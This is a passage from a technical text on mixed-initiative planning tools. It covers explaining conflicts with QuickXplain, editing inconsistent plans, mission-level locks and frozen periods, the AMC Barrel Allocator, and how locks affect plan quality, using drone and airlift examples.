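| 6 | Deadline, lock | Yes | The earliest start or the gap is needed |
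| 7 | Deadline, lock, earliest start | Yes | The gap is needed |
| 8 | Deadline, lock, gap | No | The earliest start is not needed |

The result is the gap, the deadline and the lock, which together with the durations make up the conflict set in the first table. Rodler (2020) found that even professors who specialise in algorithms had to write out every step of an example to follow the method, and *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* gives a full proof that it works. The result is minimal because QuickXplain keeps a constraint only after checking that all the other constraints still under consideration are feasible without it. The rest of the final conflict set comes from those other constraints, so it is also feasible without that constraint.

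The deletion filter would need fewer than eight checks for a list this short. QuickXplain saves checks when most of the list is irrelevant to the conflict. If check 3 had been infeasible, QuickXplain would have discarded the deadline and the lock together, and on a long list one check can discard hundreds of constraints. For a conflict set of four among 1,024 constraints, QuickXplain needs at most about 72 checks, while the deletion filter needs 1,024.

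The order of the list matters when there are several conflict sets. Junker designed the method to favor constraints the user considers important, which go at the front. A tool designed to avoid disturbing an operator can put the lock last. If the result does not include the lock, releasing it alone would not make the plan feasible, so there is no reason to ask the operator to release it.

### Conflict sets too long to read

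A minimal conflict set can still be very long. Bresina and colleagues write that the clearest lesson from MAPGEN was that the software needed to provide better explanations, especially when it could not insert an activity or move one past a limit. MAPGEN could already display a conflict set, which its developers called a nogood. Operators found this useful while editing constraints, but during plan building only the developers used it, and only for debugging, because the sets could include hundreds of constraints, too many for an operator to work through in time.

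Much of this length came from how MAPGEN built plans. When it added an activity, it also began enforcing that activity's constraints, which often clashed with orderings the solver had already chosen. Those orderings could involve small steps inside larger activities. If a large activity's duration contributed to the conflict, the conflict set included every constraint on the steps that determined that duration. The Constraint Editor avoided these problems because it dealt only with top-level activities and left out the solver's orderings.

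Bresina and colleagues tried two ways to shorten the conflict sets. One replaced all the steps inside an activity with a single statement of its duration. The other combined chains of durations and scientists' constraints, both of which the operator should already know. Together, the two methods shortened a conflict set about tenfold on examples from the mission. A set of 300 entries would still have about 30, which is a lot to read before an approval meeting. The researchers also considered summarising long chains of the solver's own orderings, but any summary could contain a statement that the operator did not understand, so they suggested letting the operator expand each part of it.

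A planning tool should try reversing its own ordering choices before it asks an operator to release a lock. In the earlier example with task R, the solver had arbitrarily put P before R, so it rejected a lock that would have worked with R before P. The conflict set would list both the lock and the solver's ordering.

In Khan's satellite tests, conflict sets averaged 2.1 constraints and never had more than three. Khan also labelled each constraint with a category that operators would recognise, such as storage or downlink, so the tool could report several storage limits as one problem. But these tests used a single case with ten requested images and 110 constraints. Rover plans may produce longer conflict sets, particularly if the model includes every step of every activity.

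### Editing a plan that is already inconsistent

MAPGEN kept its underlying plan consistent at all times, which sometimes made simple edits awkward. Barrett and Starbird's *Drudgery Relieving Commands for Mixed Initiative Planning* describes an operator trying to move a row of activities from after a communications session to before it. The activities could not overlap the session, so MAPGEN blocked the move. Some operators deleted the session, moved the activities and put the session back. Forgetting to put it back would have been a major mistake, because communication times were among the few fixed points in the plan. Swapping two activities often required a similar workaround.

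Barrett and Starbird proposed letting the operator break any constraint at any time, while the program enforces only the constraints that currently hold. Suppose P starts at 10:40, Q starts at 11:30, and the deadline has just moved to 11:40. Q breaks the new deadline, so the program stops enforcing it but still enforces the gap and the lock on P. The operator unlocks P and drags Q five minutes earlier. The program moves P to 10:35 to preserve the gap. Q now meets the deadline, so the program enforces it again from the next update.

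The program can do this without searching for a new plan. It uses the Floyd–Warshall algorithm to calculate the limits between every pair of activities, then checks each move against them. The same command on the same plan therefore always has the same effect, and turning a constraint back on never moves an activity. A command that would violate an enforced constraint fails, and the operator can turn off enforcement and try again. Barrett and Starbird considered commands that would instead break as few constraints as possible. These might be more useful, but their effects would be harder for operators to predict.

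They also had trouble defining a command called "repair-or-discard", which would remove activities to resolve conflicts. Removing every selected activity would resolve all the conflicts, but the operator is unlikely to want that, so an automated repair needs instructions about what it may remove.

This approach suits an operator who is still drafting a plan and already knows which conflicts to fix. It also raises the risk of sending out a plan with an unresolved conflict, so the tool should list every broken constraint and require the operator to fix or explicitly waive each one before approval. In Barrett and Starbird's design, a lock is a yes-or-no mark that fixes an activity at its current time, so if the operator unlocks P, moves it to 10:35 and locks it again, nothing records that P was supposed to start at 10:40.

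### Answering "why not?"

Operators often ask about a particular alternative instead of the whole plan, such as why the solver did not send drone B to site Z. To answer such a contrastive question, the program can add the alternative to the problem as a constraint and check for conflicts. Lera-Leri and colleagues also require the result to be at least as good as the current plan. If any conflict set leaves out this quality requirement, the alternative is impossible. If every conflict set includes it, the alternative is possible but worse. If there is no conflict, the alternative is just as good.

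With drone A locked to site Y, all three answers occur in the drone example:

| Question | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why isn't C at site Y? | Conflict with the lock and the limit of one drone per site | Impossible unless someone releases the lock |
| Before the wind, why isn't B at site Z? | Conflict only if the total must be 17 minutes or less | Possible, but six minutes slower |
| After the wind, why isn't B at site Z? | No conflict | It would take 23 minutes, the same as the current plan |

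A language model explaining a plan without help can get the last case wrong. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked GPT-4o why a degree plan did not put a course in semester 3. Semester 3 would have been equally good, but GPT-4o answered that putting the course there would violate the prerequisites of other courses. Its answer followed the question's mistaken implication that something must be wrong with the alternative.

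GPT-4o explained conflicts better when a solver first found the conflict set. When given only a list of the constraints in that set, it mentioned 64% of the relevant reasons for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. When the researchers also told it how the constraints were connected, it mentioned 84% and 85%. They chose the model in March 2025, and current models are much stronger. The scores measure only the share of relevant reasons mentioned, and nobody tested whether the explanations helped people make better decisions.

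An explanation that the developer builds separately from the solver can also include irrelevant reasons. Khan compared conflict sets with a program that examined the finished satellite schedule and listed what seemed to block each image. For two of the seven images that no schedule could include, the program cited a missing connection to the ground as well as the real obstacle, a lack of storage on the satellite. An operator might have paid for an extra ground contact that would not have helped.

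Three other images had two possible routes. One group of satellites had no connection to the ground station, and the remaining satellite lacked storage. Either adding a connection or freeing some storage would have worked, but the comparison program reported only the missing connection each time. An operator needs to know about both repairs to choose the easier one.

A good explanation should also tell the operator what they do not already know. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) treats some failures as a mismatch between two models, where a problem has a solution in the person's model but not in the software's, and the explanation has to reconcile them. The paper also describes explaining why no plan exists as a largely open and understudied problem. In the timing example, the operator probably knows how long P and Q take and remembers setting the lock. The new information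 is that the deadline has moved to 11:40, so the message should begin with that.

Some tools show the problem before the user makes a choice. *ASP-driven User-interaction with Clinguin* (2025) describes an interface that displays infeasible options in red. The user can still select one to see which earlier selections conflict with it. A planning tool could show the 10:40 start in red as soon as Q's deadline changed, instead of waiting for someone to ask for a new plan.

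#### Tests with users

Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of presenting conflicts and corrections. They asked 131 people recruited online to plan a parent's afternoon that had too many activities to fit. Half chose from a fixed list of questions and received standard answers. The others could also write their own questions to a chat interface built on a language model, which passed them to a program that calculated the conflicts. Out of a possible 27, the average score was 20.5 with the standard answers and 20.8 with the chat. The difference was not significant, but people who used the chat rated the explanations more helpful. An earlier study found that explanations of this kind were more effective than none, so the content of an explanation may matter more than whether people get it through a chat.

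People who schedule work for a living have also tested explanations. *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (2025) reports a study in which 28 employees of the company Terranova revised schedules, half of them by hand and half with a tool that pointed out problems and suggested changes. With the tool, 74% of answers were correct and the median time per question was 71 seconds, compared with 54% and 368 seconds by hand. The study used the tool's own checks to judge correctness, which may have favored people using the tool.

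Only 29% of the schedules for the hardest question were correct. A job needed two instruments, which the schedule had assigned to different workers. The tool kept suggesting moving the job from one worker to the other, which could not help, because one of the instruments had to be moved first. A tool that explains one violation at a time can lead an operator to repeat failed changes when the repair has to be made elsewhere, whereas a conflict set would include the assignments of both instruments.

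### Refusing, asking, relaxing or acting

When the software finds a conflict, it can refuse the change and keep the old plan, ask the operator, relax a constraint according to a list of priorities, or act first and report afterwards. The right choice depends on whether the old plan still works and how long a decision can wait.

Refusing makes sense when the conflict comes from an optional request, such as a super-move in MAPGEN, because the operator still has a valid plan. Refusing does not work when conditions outside the plan have changed. If the software left P and Q at their old times, the plan would miss the 11:40 deadline.

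Users disagree about whether software should block a plan it expects to fail or only warn about it. In *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016) tested a system that warns fire commanders when their plan cannot succeed, for example because they have too few large fire engines. Six of seven people preferred the advance alerts to replanning after a failure. Four wanted an alert to stop the plan from going out, while the others wanted a warning they could ignore. Seven people are too few to settle the question, but both views are reasonable. An operator may know about an engine missing from the model, and a block would then stop a good plan.

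Asking is best when the operator can answer in time, because the conflict set often includes things whose importance the model does not represent. But the options disappear as the mission goes on. If P starts at 10:40 as locked, these are the latest times to decide on each repair, assuming that changes take effect immediately:

| Repair | Decide by |
|---|---|
| Start P five minutes early | 10:35 |
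| Cut P to 15 minutes | 10:55 |
| Cut the gap to 25 minutes | 11:25 |
| Cut Q to 10 minutes or extend the deadline | 11:40 |

If the deadline changes at 10:20, the operator has 15 minutes to consider all the repairs. The software should show when the next option will expire and what it will do if nobody answers. If there is no answer by 10:35, it should usually keep the lock, because the other repairs are still available. Starting P early would permanently remove the operator's choice.

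Relaxing by priority saves time if someone has agreed on the priorities beforehand. For example, if the engineer has already said that the gap can shrink to 20 minutes when necessary, the solver can cut it to 25 without further approval. A simple ranking is less reliable because it doesn't account for the size of the change. If the lock ranks above the gap, the solver could remove the whole gap to avoid moving P by five minutes.

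Khan's method gives each possible change a penalty based on its size, and considers only changes to things the operator can control. It might report that an image would fit if the operator accepted 28% cloud cover instead of 20%. The scheduler then has to solve the full problem again to check that the repair works. Khan tested repairs based on the conflict sets, but not the full method with penalties. Choosing the penalties may also be difficult. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers only "hard" and "soft" constraints because earlier users struggled with numerical settings for strictness. Operators may find it easier to set limits, such as "the gap may shrink to 20 minutes", than penalties.

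A tool that drops tasks by priority should also distinguish tasks that cannot fit into the plan from tasks the solver stopped trying to place. An activity that MAPGEN rejected because placing it took too much effort might still have fitted, so its rejection did not show that an operator had to release a lock.

The software is justified in breaking a lock first and reporting it later when waiting would cause harm or nobody can answer. Suppose drone A is flying to site Y under a hard lock, a strong headwind drains its battery, and continuing would leave too little power to return. If the radio link is down, the software should turn the drone around and report this as soon as it can. It should do the same if the operator is reachable but could not reply before the drone passed the point of no return.

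A hard lock can keep its meaning if the operator authorises its release in advance, with a condition such as "this lock ends if A needs its remaining battery to get home". The solver may then change A's task for that reason, but not to save flight time. In QuickXplain, the battery needed to get home would be among the constraints the program treats as given, so the program would never suggest giving it up to keep the lock.

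Some safety limits in a model are physical and cannot be waived, while others are rules that an authorised person may relax. The power that A needs to fly home is a physical limit. A rule that A must land with a 20% reserve is a safety margin, and the mission commander may be allowed to reduce it to 15% in an emergency. The solver should not make that decision on its own, and neither should an operator who is authorised only to release locks. The model should therefore store physical limits separately from rules, and record who may waive each rule.

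An operator should release only as much of a lock as the conflict requires. To repair the P-Q plan, the operator can let P start up to five minutes early instead of removing the lock. The record should keep the original time, the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. If the other mission later gives the antenna back and Q's deadline returns to 12:00, the software can offer to restore the 10:40 start. It should not restore that time automatically, because a ground team may by then have arranged to be ready at 10:35.

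## Locks across a whole mission

The locks on drone A and task P each fixed part of one vehicle's plan. Other decisions apply to the whole mission. For example, a commander might want one drone to stay at base in case another fails, but not care which one. The solver has to apply that decision to all the drones together, and everyone who plans for any of them needs to know about it.

### Locks that cover several vehicles

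Even a lock on one vehicle affects the others. With A at site Y, B and C can go only to X and Z. If a second operator then locks B to X, C has to go to Z, although nobody made a decision about C. Mission-level locks restrict all the vehicles directly:

| What the lock fixes | Example | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| The list of objectives | Photograph X and Y today | Every plan must include both sites, whichever drones go |
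| The order of phases | Finish the safety survey before any photography | The start of every photography task |
| A reserve | Keep one drone at base | How many drones can fly at once |
| A closed area | Stay out of the valley until noon | Every route, including those of drones that join later |
| A shared deadline | Have every drone back by 16:00 | The last task of each drone |
| Another unit's plan | A helicopter crew is using the landing area from 11:00 to 11:40 | Everything that would get in the crew's way |

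Locking the objectives does not fix which vehicle does which task. In OPS-USERS, an experimental system covered in a later section, the operator chooses the tasks, and the vehicles divide them among themselves.

An operator could build some of these locks from smaller ones, but the result would be clumsy or incomplete. If 10 survey tasks have to finish before 12 photography tasks start, locking the order of every survey-photography pair takes 120 constraints. Adding a "survey complete" event to the time network takes only 22, because 10 tasks must end before it and 12 must start after it. An operator could also close an area by locking each drone's route separately, but a fourth drone that joined at 10:30 would not have a lock.

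No combination of locks on individual drones is equivalent to a reserve. Suppose the commander requires photographs of X and Y, and wants Z as well if a drone is free. Each drone can still take only one site, so keeping a drone in reserve means leaving out Z. With the original flight times, the choices are:

| Drone in reserve | Best way to cover X and Y | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | B-X, C-Y | 12 |
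| B | A-X, C-Y | 11 |
| C | A-X, B-Y | 9 |

The solver keeps C at base. An operator might then lock C there, which would work until conditions changed. If a headwind at B's launch point added four minutes to each of B's flights, the best plan with C at base would take 13 minutes. The commander's actual rule would let the solver keep B at base instead and send C to site Y, for a total of 11 minutes.

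A lock on one drone restricts only that drone, so separate locks cannot limit the mission to two drones in flight without also ruling out acceptable plans. Each drone flies in some acceptable plans and stays at base in others, so its lock would have to allow both. All three drones could then fly at once. In the integer program, the operator needs a constraint that all nine variables add up to no more than 2. In max-sum, limiting each drone's options would not work either, so the graph needs an extra node, connected to all three drones, that gives a huge negative score if they all fly.

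### The AMC Barrel Allocator

The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command (AMC) transports cargo and passengers and refuels aircraft in flight. Its planners, called Barrel Masters, decide which wing, a unit with its own aircraft, will fly each mission. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling*, Barrel Masters missed opportunities to use aircraft more efficiently because of the size of the problem and the time pressure. The institute's researchers built the Barrel Allocator, a mixed-initiative tool, to find those opportunities.

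Mission requests keep arriving, and planners have to act on them without knowing what will come next. Smith, Becker and Kramer (2004), in *Continuous Management of Airlift and Tanker Resources*, explain that after sending out a decision, planners have to weigh any later improvement against the disruption of changing it. The tool therefore reoptimised only part of the schedule at a time. When a more important mission came in, the tool made room for it while disturbing as few existing missions as possible. Becker and Smith (2000), in *Mixed-Initiative Resource Management*, describe how it could also merge missions to reduce the time aircraft spend flying empty.

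#### Making room for another mission

In Kramer and Smith (2004), in *Task Swapping for Schedule Improvement*, each mission has a priority, a time window and a set of wings that could fly it. Each wing has a limited number of aircraft. A mission ties up an aircraft from the time it leaves its home base for the pickup point until it gets back from the destination. The tool first fills the schedule in order of priority. A procedure called MissionSwap then tries to fit in each mission that is left over:

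1. It finds every period in the new mission's possible time range when a suitable wing has no free aircraft.
2. It takes one mission out of each of these periods.
3. It inserts the new mission and marks it as "protected", so that later steps cannot take it out.
4. It looks for new places for the displaced missions, starting with the least flexible.
5. If a displaced mission does not fit, the procedure treats it as a new mission and returns to step 1.
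6. If it cannot find places for them all, it restores the old schedule.

MissionSwap therefore never drops a scheduled mission to make room for another, which in effect locks each mission's inclusion in the schedule. It may still move a mission to another wing or time, which could be just as disruptive for a crew that has begun to prepare. It even lets a low-priority mission displace a high-priority one, provided both end up in the schedule.

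The published version of MissionSwap starts with no protected missions. A developer could instead start by protecting every mission that the planners had already sent to a wing. MissionSwap could then never remove those missions, so they would keep their wing and their time.

When MissionSwap has to choose which mission to displace, one of its rules picks the mission with the lowest value of:

average time an aircraft is needed / length of the time window

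The average covers all the wings that could fly the mission. A mission that needs an aircraft for two days in a ten-day window scores 0.2, while one that needs two days in a three-day window scores 0.67. The rule displaces the first because it should be easier to place elsewhere. Locking a mission that has little room to move is therefore likely to change little, but locking many missions with long windows leaves MissionSwap with only the difficult ones to move.

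Kramer and Smith tested the procedure on 100 problems, made by randomly removing up to half of the aircraft capacity from a tutorial data set. On average, 21.8 missions did not fit at first:

| Version of MissionSwap, using the flexibility rule | Missions still left out | Average run time |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14.8 | 529 seconds |
| Takes out no more missions once a period has a free aircraft | 14.4 | 78 seconds |
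| Also stops once it has cleared a long enough gap | 14.7 | 44 seconds |

Displacing fewer missions made the search much faster and had little effect on how many missions fitted in. A longer search with some random choices reduced the average to 12.1 but took about 13 minutes. These tests did not count how many missions ended up with a different wing or time, which would matter more to the wings than the number displaced during the search. In *Maximizing Availability*, Kramer and Smith (2005) later placed displaced missions where predicted spare capacity was greatest, instead of at the earliest possible time. This fitted in more missions and made the schedules more stable.

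#### Leaving choices to the planner

Planners could let the Barrel Allocator assign missions automatically or use it semi-automatically to generate and compare options. Kramer and Smith (2002), in *Optimizing for Change*, argue that even an optimal plan is of little use if the system's users cannot understand it. MAPGEN's operators had trouble understanding the plans that "plan all" produced.

If the tool could not meet every requirement, it compared different ways of relaxing the constraints. A planner might have to choose between delivering a load a day late and using one more aircraft than a wing had agreed to provide. Comparing complete options lets the planner see what relaxing each constraint would achieve before asking anyone to agree to it.

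Using historical data, Carnegie Mellon's researchers found "the potential for substantial reduction in non-productive flying time". The savings came from choosing wings better, combining missions and coordinating tankers with airlift. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute page does not give the size of the savings or the number of earlier decisions the tool would have changed to achieve them.

Adoption took longer than the developers expected. They first planned for the tool to enter operational use in August 1999, then in early 2000. Its airlift component became an experimental module in AMC's planning system in September 2000. In 2004, Smith and colleagues still described the technology as moving into operational use.

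### Changing missions already under way

Once a mission has started, some of its decisions cannot be changed, and others affect people in several offices. *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes a prototype for this situation, the Flight Manager Assistant. Flight managers at AMC each looked after individual missions. They had too much data to monitor and tended to solve problems in ways that harmed other missions.

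A manager might hold an aircraft on the ground for four hours because of fog. Its load could still arrive on time, but the aircraft might then miss its next pickup, which is another manager's responsibility. If the first manager's tool shows only the first mission, the delay looks harmless.

The Flight Manager Assistant monitored weather, airports and aircraft for situations that needed action. It then used a scheduling tool to work out the effects on other missions and find suitable changes. Another part of the software structured the communication between the planning and execution offices. In the fog example, the two managers and the planning office could decide together whether to hold the aircraft or find another one for the next pickup.

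Fog is one of many possible causes of a schedule change. USTRANSCOM, the US military's transportation command, lists closed runways and airfields, air traffic control issues, expired clearances, and problems with crews or aircraft among the reasons for updating a schedule. A hard lock on every detail of a published mission could therefore easily become impossible to keep. According to USTRANSCOM, a later scheduling tool, GMS, is meant to give planners options for limiting the effect of a change on missions planned or in progress.

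### Frozen periods

Crews need notice of what they will be doing, but planners may not have time to lock each mission by hand. A frozen period automatically locks everything due within a set time. If the period is two days, a mission due at noon on Wednesday is locked at noon on Monday.

The frozen period should be at least as long as people need to prepare for a change. Suppose the three drones are due to take off at 10:00 and their ground crews need ten minutes to load new routes. At 09:52, the wind rises and slows C's flight to site Z. With a ten-minute frozen period, the solver must keep the existing plan, which now takes 23 minutes. With a five-minute period, it could switch to the 19-minute plan, but the crews would not be ready by 10:00. If the operator has already locked A to site Y, the freeze adds no time, because 23 minutes is the shortest possible total with that lock.

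#### Factory schedules

Factories also use frozen periods. A master production schedule lists the products a factory will make in the coming weeks, and software uses it to calculate when to order or make the parts. A small change to the schedule can alter many of those orders, a problem known as nervousness. *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* uses simulations to evaluate five remedies, including freezing the schedule, penalizing changes and holding safety stocks. These three roughly correspond to hard locks, soft locks and a reserve.

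*Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* reports simulations in which freezing up to half of the planning horizon had only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs. In a 12-week schedule, half would be the next six weeks.

Mission planners should not simply copy the 50% figure. A factory can often meet an unexpected order from stock, but a drone team has no stored photographs of a site nobody has visited. A reserve drone serves a similar purpose to stock because it can respond to an urgent request without changing the frozen plan. A mission with a reserve can therefore have a longer frozen period than one without.

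#### Flights arriving at an airport

Software that sequences flights into a busy airport often fixes each flight's arrival time once the flight is close enough, a point called the freeze horizon. This gives controllers a steady sequence. But a flight from a nearby airport may take off after the sequence is frozen.

Suppose the airport can accept one flight every two minutes and has frozen arrivals at 10:30, 10:32 and so on until 10:40. A short flight then takes off and could arrive at 10:31. If the sequence stays frozen, the new flight has to wait until 10:42, a delay of 11 minutes. If the software could insert it at 10:32, it would be one minute late and the five flights behind it would each be two minutes late. The total delay is 11 minutes either way, but the freeze puts all of it on the new flight.

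A longer freeze horizon takes in more nearby airports, so more flights face this disadvantage. The same happens in a mission when one team can plan days ahead and another receives its requests at the last minute. The length of a frozen period should therefore reflect who tends to ask late and why, as well as preparation time. The frozen period also needs exceptions for emergencies and breakdowns, with the same release rules as any other hard lock.

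### Keeping everyone's list of locks current

Planners that share a mission can together break a mission-level lock even when each follows it. Suppose drone A is flying, B and C are at base, and the commander wants at least one drone in reserve. One planner counts C as the reserve and launches B. At the same moment, another counts B as the reserve and launches C, which leaves all three drones in the air and none in reserve.

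To prevent this, the software has to check the rule again as each change reaches the shared list. Stopping two people from editing the same drone would not have helped, because the planners edited different drones. One way to do the check is to number the versions of the list. Both planners start from version 7, and the first launch creates version 8. The software rejects the second launch because it was based on version 7, and the second planner then sees that C is the only drone left at base.

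This requires both planners to be able to reach the shared list. If they might lose contact with it, the commander could put one of them in charge of every launch from the reserve. That may delay some launches, but it maintains the rule without a shared list.

#### Vehicles out of contact

A vehicle that loses contact continues with the last list it received. If the operator has since released A's lock on site Y and sent B there, A may waste a flight photographing the same site. If the operator has closed the valley so that a helicopter can use it, A could fly into the helicopter's path.

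The operator therefore should not treat a new lock as effective for A until A has confirmed it. Until then, the other vehicles have to treat A's last confirmed plan as a hard lock that nobody can release, and plan around whatever it allows A to do.

This could keep the valley closed to the helicopter for hours. Giving each permission an expiry time limits the wait. Suppose A may use the valley until 10:40 and loses contact at 10:05. At 10:20, a helicopter crew asks to use the valley. If A were in contact, the operator could order it out and let the helicopter in once A confirmed it had left. Without contact, the crew has to wait until 10:40, plus a margin in case the clocks differ. A must also leave before its permission expires, so if crossing the valley takes five minutes, A should not enter after 10:35. Shorter permissions would reduce the wait but need more frequent renewal, which is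 difficult over an unreliable radio link.

#### Agreements outside the software

The software cannot enforce an agreement that nobody has entered. If two planners agree by phone to save an aircraft for Thursday, the solver may still use it on Wednesday. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that AMC's operations center had replaced phone calls between staff with chat messages, which the center and its partners at MIT could then automate. Even digital information may not reach every tool. AMC's ARTIV software could already produce recommendations for each aircraft, but could not yet export them to the center's tasking tools. Similarly, a lock set in one program would have no effect in another until someone copied it there.

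### Whose lock takes precedence

Locks set by different people can conflict even if each is reasonable and no two of them are incompatible. Suppose the drone mission has these four:

| Person | Lock |
|---|---|
| Commander | Someone must photograph X |
| Commander | One drone stays in reserve |
| Morning planner | A photographs Y |
| Survey team | C photographs Z |

Any three of these can hold together, but all four conflict because they leave B as the only drone for site X and also require it to stay at base. If the commander's decisions take precedence, either the planner or the survey team has to give way. Neither has authority over the other, so rank can't determine which. Keeping the older lock would reward people for locking things early, while keeping the newer one would let anyone override a colleague. The commander or a shared superior should decide, using the recorded reasons. The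 best answer may be for the commander to give up the reserve for a few minutes after seeing how it restricts the plan.

Priorities settle many such conflicts in advance. AMC's regular routes, called channel missions, often do not fly as scheduled because less predictable missions have higher priority (Koepke, Armacost and colleagues, 2008, *An integer programming approach to support the US Air Force's air mobility network*). Publishing a channel schedule therefore doesn't lock it. In SLDinfo's *Channel Missions at the TACC*, a planner confirmed that when a more important mission took an aircraft, the planners had to deal with the shortfall and complaints. Commercial aircraft could sometimes fill the gap, but around Christmas carriers could earn more elsewhere and did not bid.

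Ownership can matter more than rank or priority. In SLDinfo's *The Adjudication Piece* (2011), Major Corinne Bonner, who matched missions with aircraft, said that demand for tankers far exceeded supply and that the control center could normally task only active-duty tankers. SLDinfo's *Global Airlift, Tanking and Medevac Missions and the TACC* notes that most tankers belonged to the reserves. Another unit's tanker schedule was fixed for the center's solver, however much changing it might have helped.

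*Modeling Aerial Refueling Operations* calculates that National Guard tanker units could save a significant number of flying hours if they gave some control over their schedules to a central authority, which would match their training flights with those of the aircraft they refuel. That saving does not account for the freedom the units would lose to arrange flights around their own needs. As a compromise, each unit could lock the flights that matter most to it and let the central authority schedule the rest.

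If no one has authority over all the parties, someone has to negotiate. Missions that use the Deep Space Network do this through proposals that every affected mission must accept. The US Air Force's satellite control network uses human schedulers, who arbitrate with outside agencies after software has reduced the number of conflicts. *Trading Places*, a study of that network's scheduling, reports that these schedulers consider no conflict worse than any other. They say that starting with fewer conflicts reduces their workload, their communication with the agencies and the time they need to finish a schedule. Their software should therefore minimise the number of conflicts, whereas AMC's software has to account for which missions are more important.

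A commander can also influence the whole plan without locking any of it. Aviation Digest (2025) describes a US Army planning model that balances three of the commander's priorities: supporting as many requests as possible, using few aircraft and keeping total flight time low. The weight of each priority can be adjusted, and the model gives planners several options to choose from. Giving more weight to using few aircraft would make it more likely that one stays free for emergencies. But if the commander always needs one in reserve, that has to be a hard lock, because the model could still send every aircraft if there were enough requests.

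## What a lock costs and what it gains

The operator sent drone A to site Y, accepting a plan that takes longer than the solver's best. Whether that was a good decision depends on how much longer the plan takes and on what the solver's objective leaves out.

### The price of a lock

The price of a lock compares two plans, each the best available under its own conditions:

price = best score with the lock − best score without it

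This is for an objective that the solver minimises, such as flight time. If the solver maximises the objective, the two scores change places.

With an exact solver, which always finds the best plan, a lock never makes the plan faster. Every plan that satisfies the lock is also available without it, so the best plan without the lock takes no longer than the best plan with it.

In the drone example, the best plan without locks takes 15 minutes before the wind rises and 19 minutes afterwards. Several possible locks have these prices, in minutes:

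| Lock | Price before the wind | Price after the wind |
|---|---|---|
| A at Y | 2 | 4 |
| B at Z | 4 | 0 |
| B at X | 2 | 2 |
| A at Y and B at Z | 8 | 4 |
| A at Y and B at X | 2 | 4 |

The wind doubles the penalty for keeping A at Y but removes the penalty for locking B at Z, because the best plan now sends B there anyway. A penalty calculated in the morning may therefore be wrong by the afternoon, even if nobody has changed the lock.

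The time that two locks add together can differ from the sum of what each adds alone. Before the wind, locking A at Y adds two minutes and locking B at Z adds four, but locking both adds eight, because C is left with the nine-minute flight to X. The lock on B adds six minutes if the operator locks A first, but each lock adds four if B is locked first. If two planners set the locks, there is no single correct way to divide the eight minutes between them.

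Two locks can also add less time together than the sum of what they add separately. Before the wind, locking A at Y adds two minutes, and so does locking B at X, but locking both still adds only two, because the best plan with either lock already satisfies the other. Saving those two minutes requires releasing both locks, so an operator who tested them by releasing one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither added any time.

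### How a lock can improve a plan

A lock that makes the plan worse by the solver's objective can still make the mission better if the operator knows something that the objective omits. Suppose that poor photographs of site Y would mean sending A there afterwards, which would take ten more minutes. The lock is worth having if the chance of poor photographs, multiplied by ten minutes, is more than the time the lock adds. That chance has to be above 20% before the wind and above 40% after it. An operator who is almost certain that the other cameras will fail should keep the lock in both cases. If glare spoils the photographs on only one flight in three, the lock is worth having before the wind but not after it.

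Operators can't always put such knowledge into the model. *A Case Study in Large-Scale Interactive Optimization* (Chimani, Lesh and colleagues, 2004) describes an airlift problem with 69 aircraft, 13 airports and more than 3,600 delivery requests over a year. Experts were scheduling the airlift by hand. The customer had rejected an earlier, fully automatic system because it gave them too little control. According to the paper, the experts would have found it hard to explain some of what they knew in ordinary language, let alone enter it into a program.

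A lock can even improve the plan by the solver's own objective if the solver is a heuristic, which searches for a good plan without guaranteeing the best. Suppose a solver checks 1,000 plans a second and has ten seconds to assign ten drones to ten sites. It can check 10,000 of the 3,628,800 possible plans. If the operator locks five assignments that belong to the best plan, only 120 plans remain, and the solver can check them all in about an eighth of a second. But if one of the five assignments is wrong, the solver cannot find the best plan however long it runs, because that plan is not among the 120.

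With a heuristic solver, the measured price can therefore be negative. Call the gap between the plan that the solver finds and the best possible plan its shortfall. Then:

measured price = true price + shortfall with the lock − shortfall without it

Suppose that, before the wind, the solver runs out of time and returns the 19-minute plan, four minutes longer than the best. With A locked to Y, it finds the 17-minute plan, the best one with that lock. The measured effect of the lock on the plan's length is 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 minutes. The lock has helped the search, although the best plan with it is still two minutes longer than the best plan without it.

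### Experiments with guided search

Most of the experiments on this second benefit used HuGS, the Mitsubishi Electric tools in which users lock parts of a plan by giving them low mobility. *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2002) tested it on two tasks. In Delivery, a truck with a limited driving distance had to deliver as many packages as possible to 300 customers. In Crossing, the aim was to rearrange the points of a layered diagram so that as few lines as possible crossed.

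Four people worked on each task after two to four hours of training. Each made five ten-minute attempts guiding tabu search and five guiding a simpler exhaustive search. The researchers then ran tabu search without guidance on the same problems for two and a half hours. On average, it took 61 minutes in Delivery and 79 minutes in Crossing to match or beat ten minutes of guided tabu search. It took only 29 minutes in Delivery and 25 in Crossing to match or beat guided exhaustive search, so a better algorithm made a large difference even when a person guided the search.

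The individual trials were less favorable to guidance than those averages suggest. In this table, the average advantage covers all 20 trials of each task, including ties and those in which guidance lost. A negative number means that the unguided search did better:

| Unguided search time | Delivery: guided better / worse | Delivery: average advantage | Crossing: guided better / worse / tied | Crossing: average advantage |
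|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 16 / 4 | 1.24 | 14 / 3 / 3 | 1.55 |
| 20 minutes | 10 / 10 | 0.02 | 11 / 6 / 3 | −0.25 |
| 60 minutes | 8 / 12 | −0.48 | 10 / 8 / 2 | −1.15 |
| 150 minutes | 4 / 16 | −1.02 | 9 / 9 / 2 | −2.05 |

With equal time, guidance clearly helped. After 20 minutes, however, the unguided search had caught up in average quality on both tasks. The 61- and 79-minute figures are much longer because a few guided results were very hard to beat. Four in Delivery and nine in Crossing were still ahead when the comparison ended at 150 minutes. In Crossing, guidance also lost by larger margins than it won by, so someone who needs a reliably good plan might prefer the longer unguided search.

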